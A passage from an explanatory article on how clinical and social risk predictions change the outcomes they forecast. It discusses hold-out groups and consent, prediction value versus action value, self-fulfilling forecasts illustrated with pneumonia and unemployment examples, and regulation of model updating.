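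A lottery is easiest to justify when there isn't enough help for everyone. The school has 1,200 tutoring places for 2,000 pupils. If it assigned all of them at random, the expected number of passes would be 1,360, the same as when tutors helped whoever was nearest. The numbers match because, in this invented example, tutors chose without regard to ability and help worked equally well for everyone. Where staff can tell who would gain most, a lottery wastes that skill. A lottery may also be unethical where help could save a life, as with hospital admission for pneumonia.

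### Who should go without a score

Withholding a score is less serious than withholding treatment, but it may still harm a patient. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) describe a conflict between the interests of the individual and the population. A doctor has a duty to consider a useful score for the current patient, but if every doctor does so, retraining makes the score less accurate for later patients. Chislett and colleagues conclude that a regulator thinking about the whole population should favour a randomly chosen holdout group.

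Selecting the group involves further tradeoffs. A random sample of patients represents the population well, but those patients haven't agreed to take part. Holding out whole hospitals, as in a cluster trial, lets doctors treat all their own patients alike but makes care depend on where people live. Volunteers have consented but are seldom typical, so a model retrained on their data may work worse for everyone else.

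In the UK, developers don't necessarily need a patient's consent to train a model on health records, and doctors don't need it to use a model. Chislett and colleagues think withholding a score may require consent, because it serves other people and not necessarily the patient. But asking for consent would probably bring back the bias of a volunteer sample.

Held-out patients can still have any treatment their doctor recommends. But Chislett and colleagues say a holdout group may be unjustifiable, even with volunteers, if going without a score could lead to serious harm. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in such cases a hospital must make do with a less accurate score. They think holdout groups are easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, where the outcome isn't life-threatening and ordinary care usually finds the cases.

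James Liley and Louis Aslett co-wrote both papers, so this case for holdout groups comes largely from one circle of researchers. They support it with proofs, simulations and ethical argument. Chislett and colleagues note that the method is not yet standard practice. They prefer it to recording what doctors do in response to a score, partly because many UK healthcare settings lack the digital systems to record this. Sperrin and colleagues used British prescription records, which suggests that this problem is smaller for drugs than for less formal care.

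### Measuring what people need

A school could predict perfectly which students will fail an exam and still not know how to help them. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, 2024) summarises a mathematical study of this problem by Liu, Solon Barocas, Jon Kleinberg and Karen Levy. They distinguish a measurement's prediction value, which is how well it predicts the outcome, from its action value, which is how much it helps someone choose an action that improves the outcome.

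Suppose 100 pupils in a year will fail without help, 60 because they missed earlier lessons and 40 because they work long hours in paid jobs. Tutoring would solve the problem for those who missed lessons, and financial aid would solve it for those with jobs. A school with a perfect forecast could identify all 100, but if it gave them all tutoring, 40 would still fail. A school that tested pupils on the earlier material and asked about their jobs could help all 100. (This assumes that nobody else has either problem.)

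The study proves a general version of this for models in which every quantity is yes or no. Some other measurement is strictly more useful for choosing an action than knowing the outcome itself, unless a single action would be enough for everyone who would otherwise fail. Adding other measurements to an outcome prediction doesn't generally make it the best basis for action.

Measuring pupils' needs should also weaken the feedback loop. If the school tests pupils in September and tutors them from October, the tutoring can't change that September's results, although it may affect the next year's. A test can also record some of what otherwise only a good tutor would notice.

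The measurements take staff time, and pupils might exaggerate their working hours if financial aid depended on them. Liu describes a theoretical result, not a trial in schools, so the size of the benefit in practice is still unknown.

### Forecasts adjusted to come true

Another correction is to adjust a single forecast for the reaction it will cause, so that it comes true once people have acted on it. Zezulka and Genin object that making a forecast accurate in this way can leave people worse off. In their example, doctors admit pneumonia patients with a high predicted risk of death. A low forecast for asthmatics would lead doctors to send them home, where many would die, and a high forecast would lead to intensive treatment, which most would survive. The only forecast that would come true is a middling one, which would lead to fewer deaths than a low forecast but more than a high one.

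Suppose 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 25% die without it, and doctors send a share of them to intensive care equal to five times the predicted risk of death. The death rate is then 25% minus the prediction, so only a prediction of 12.5% comes true. At that prediction, 625 of every 1,000 asthmatics go to intensive care, and 125 die in total. If doctors had seen separate predictions for patients with intensive care (5%) and without it (25%), they could have sent all 1,000 to intensive care, and 50 would have died.

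Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a similar example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. After repeated updating, the patient's risk score might settle at 30%, which prompts milder treatment than the patient needs and keeps the actual risk at 30%.

Developers could instead choose whichever forecast leads to the best results, whether or not it is accurate. Zezulka and Genin think this would eventually fail because people would notice. They imagine modellers who want more unemployed women to get training and know that caseworkers in Graz reserve places for people at moderate risk. The modellers therefore label more women as moderate risks. When the caseworkers realise the scores have shifted, they stop trusting them and give the places to people with low scores, who are more often men.

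Zezulka and Genin recommend reporting the predicted result under each available action. "High risk" could mean that a patient will do badly unless someone intervenes, or will do badly whatever anyone does. Separate predictions for each action remove this ambiguity and can also settle some political disputes. In earlier research using Swiss employment records, Zezulka and Genin found that people at high risk of long-term unemployment had been less likely to get the most effective training, although training tended to help them more. Giving them priority would narrow the gap between women and men without raising average long-term unemployment, so officials concerned with efficiency and those concerned with need could support the same policy.

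The objection applies only to forecasts used to decide who gets help, not to those used for planning. Unlike a single forecast, predictions under intervention also require assumptions about private information, and Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that these assumptions need justification in each case.

### Rules on updating clinical models

Regulators affect which of these remedies a hospital can use. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, in the 2023 version of their paper, wrote that the European Union treated every update of a risk model as a separate score that needed new approval, while the United States was moving towards letting developers update models without asking each time. They worried that errors caused by updating could then go unnoticed. They also noted that a UK model which prescribes a specific treatment would fall under medical device regulation, so developers often offer scores for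 information only. Doctors are then free to decide how to respond, but their responses are harder to model.

In July 2025, Balcarcel and colleagues still described regulating models that change over time as a major unaddressed challenge, because traditional frameworks assume a fixed product. They also found little established guidance on how to update such models. TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting prediction models, did not require researchers to describe how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect a model's later performance.

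Balcarcel and colleagues want future rules to include continuous auditing, monitoring after deployment and periodic recalibration. A rule on recalibration would need careful wording, because the cancer centre could comply by refitting its survival model while still withholding radiotherapy from the patients who used to benefit from it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise that, before anyone uses a model, developers plan how they will update it. This is also the last time that no patient's record has been influenced by the model.
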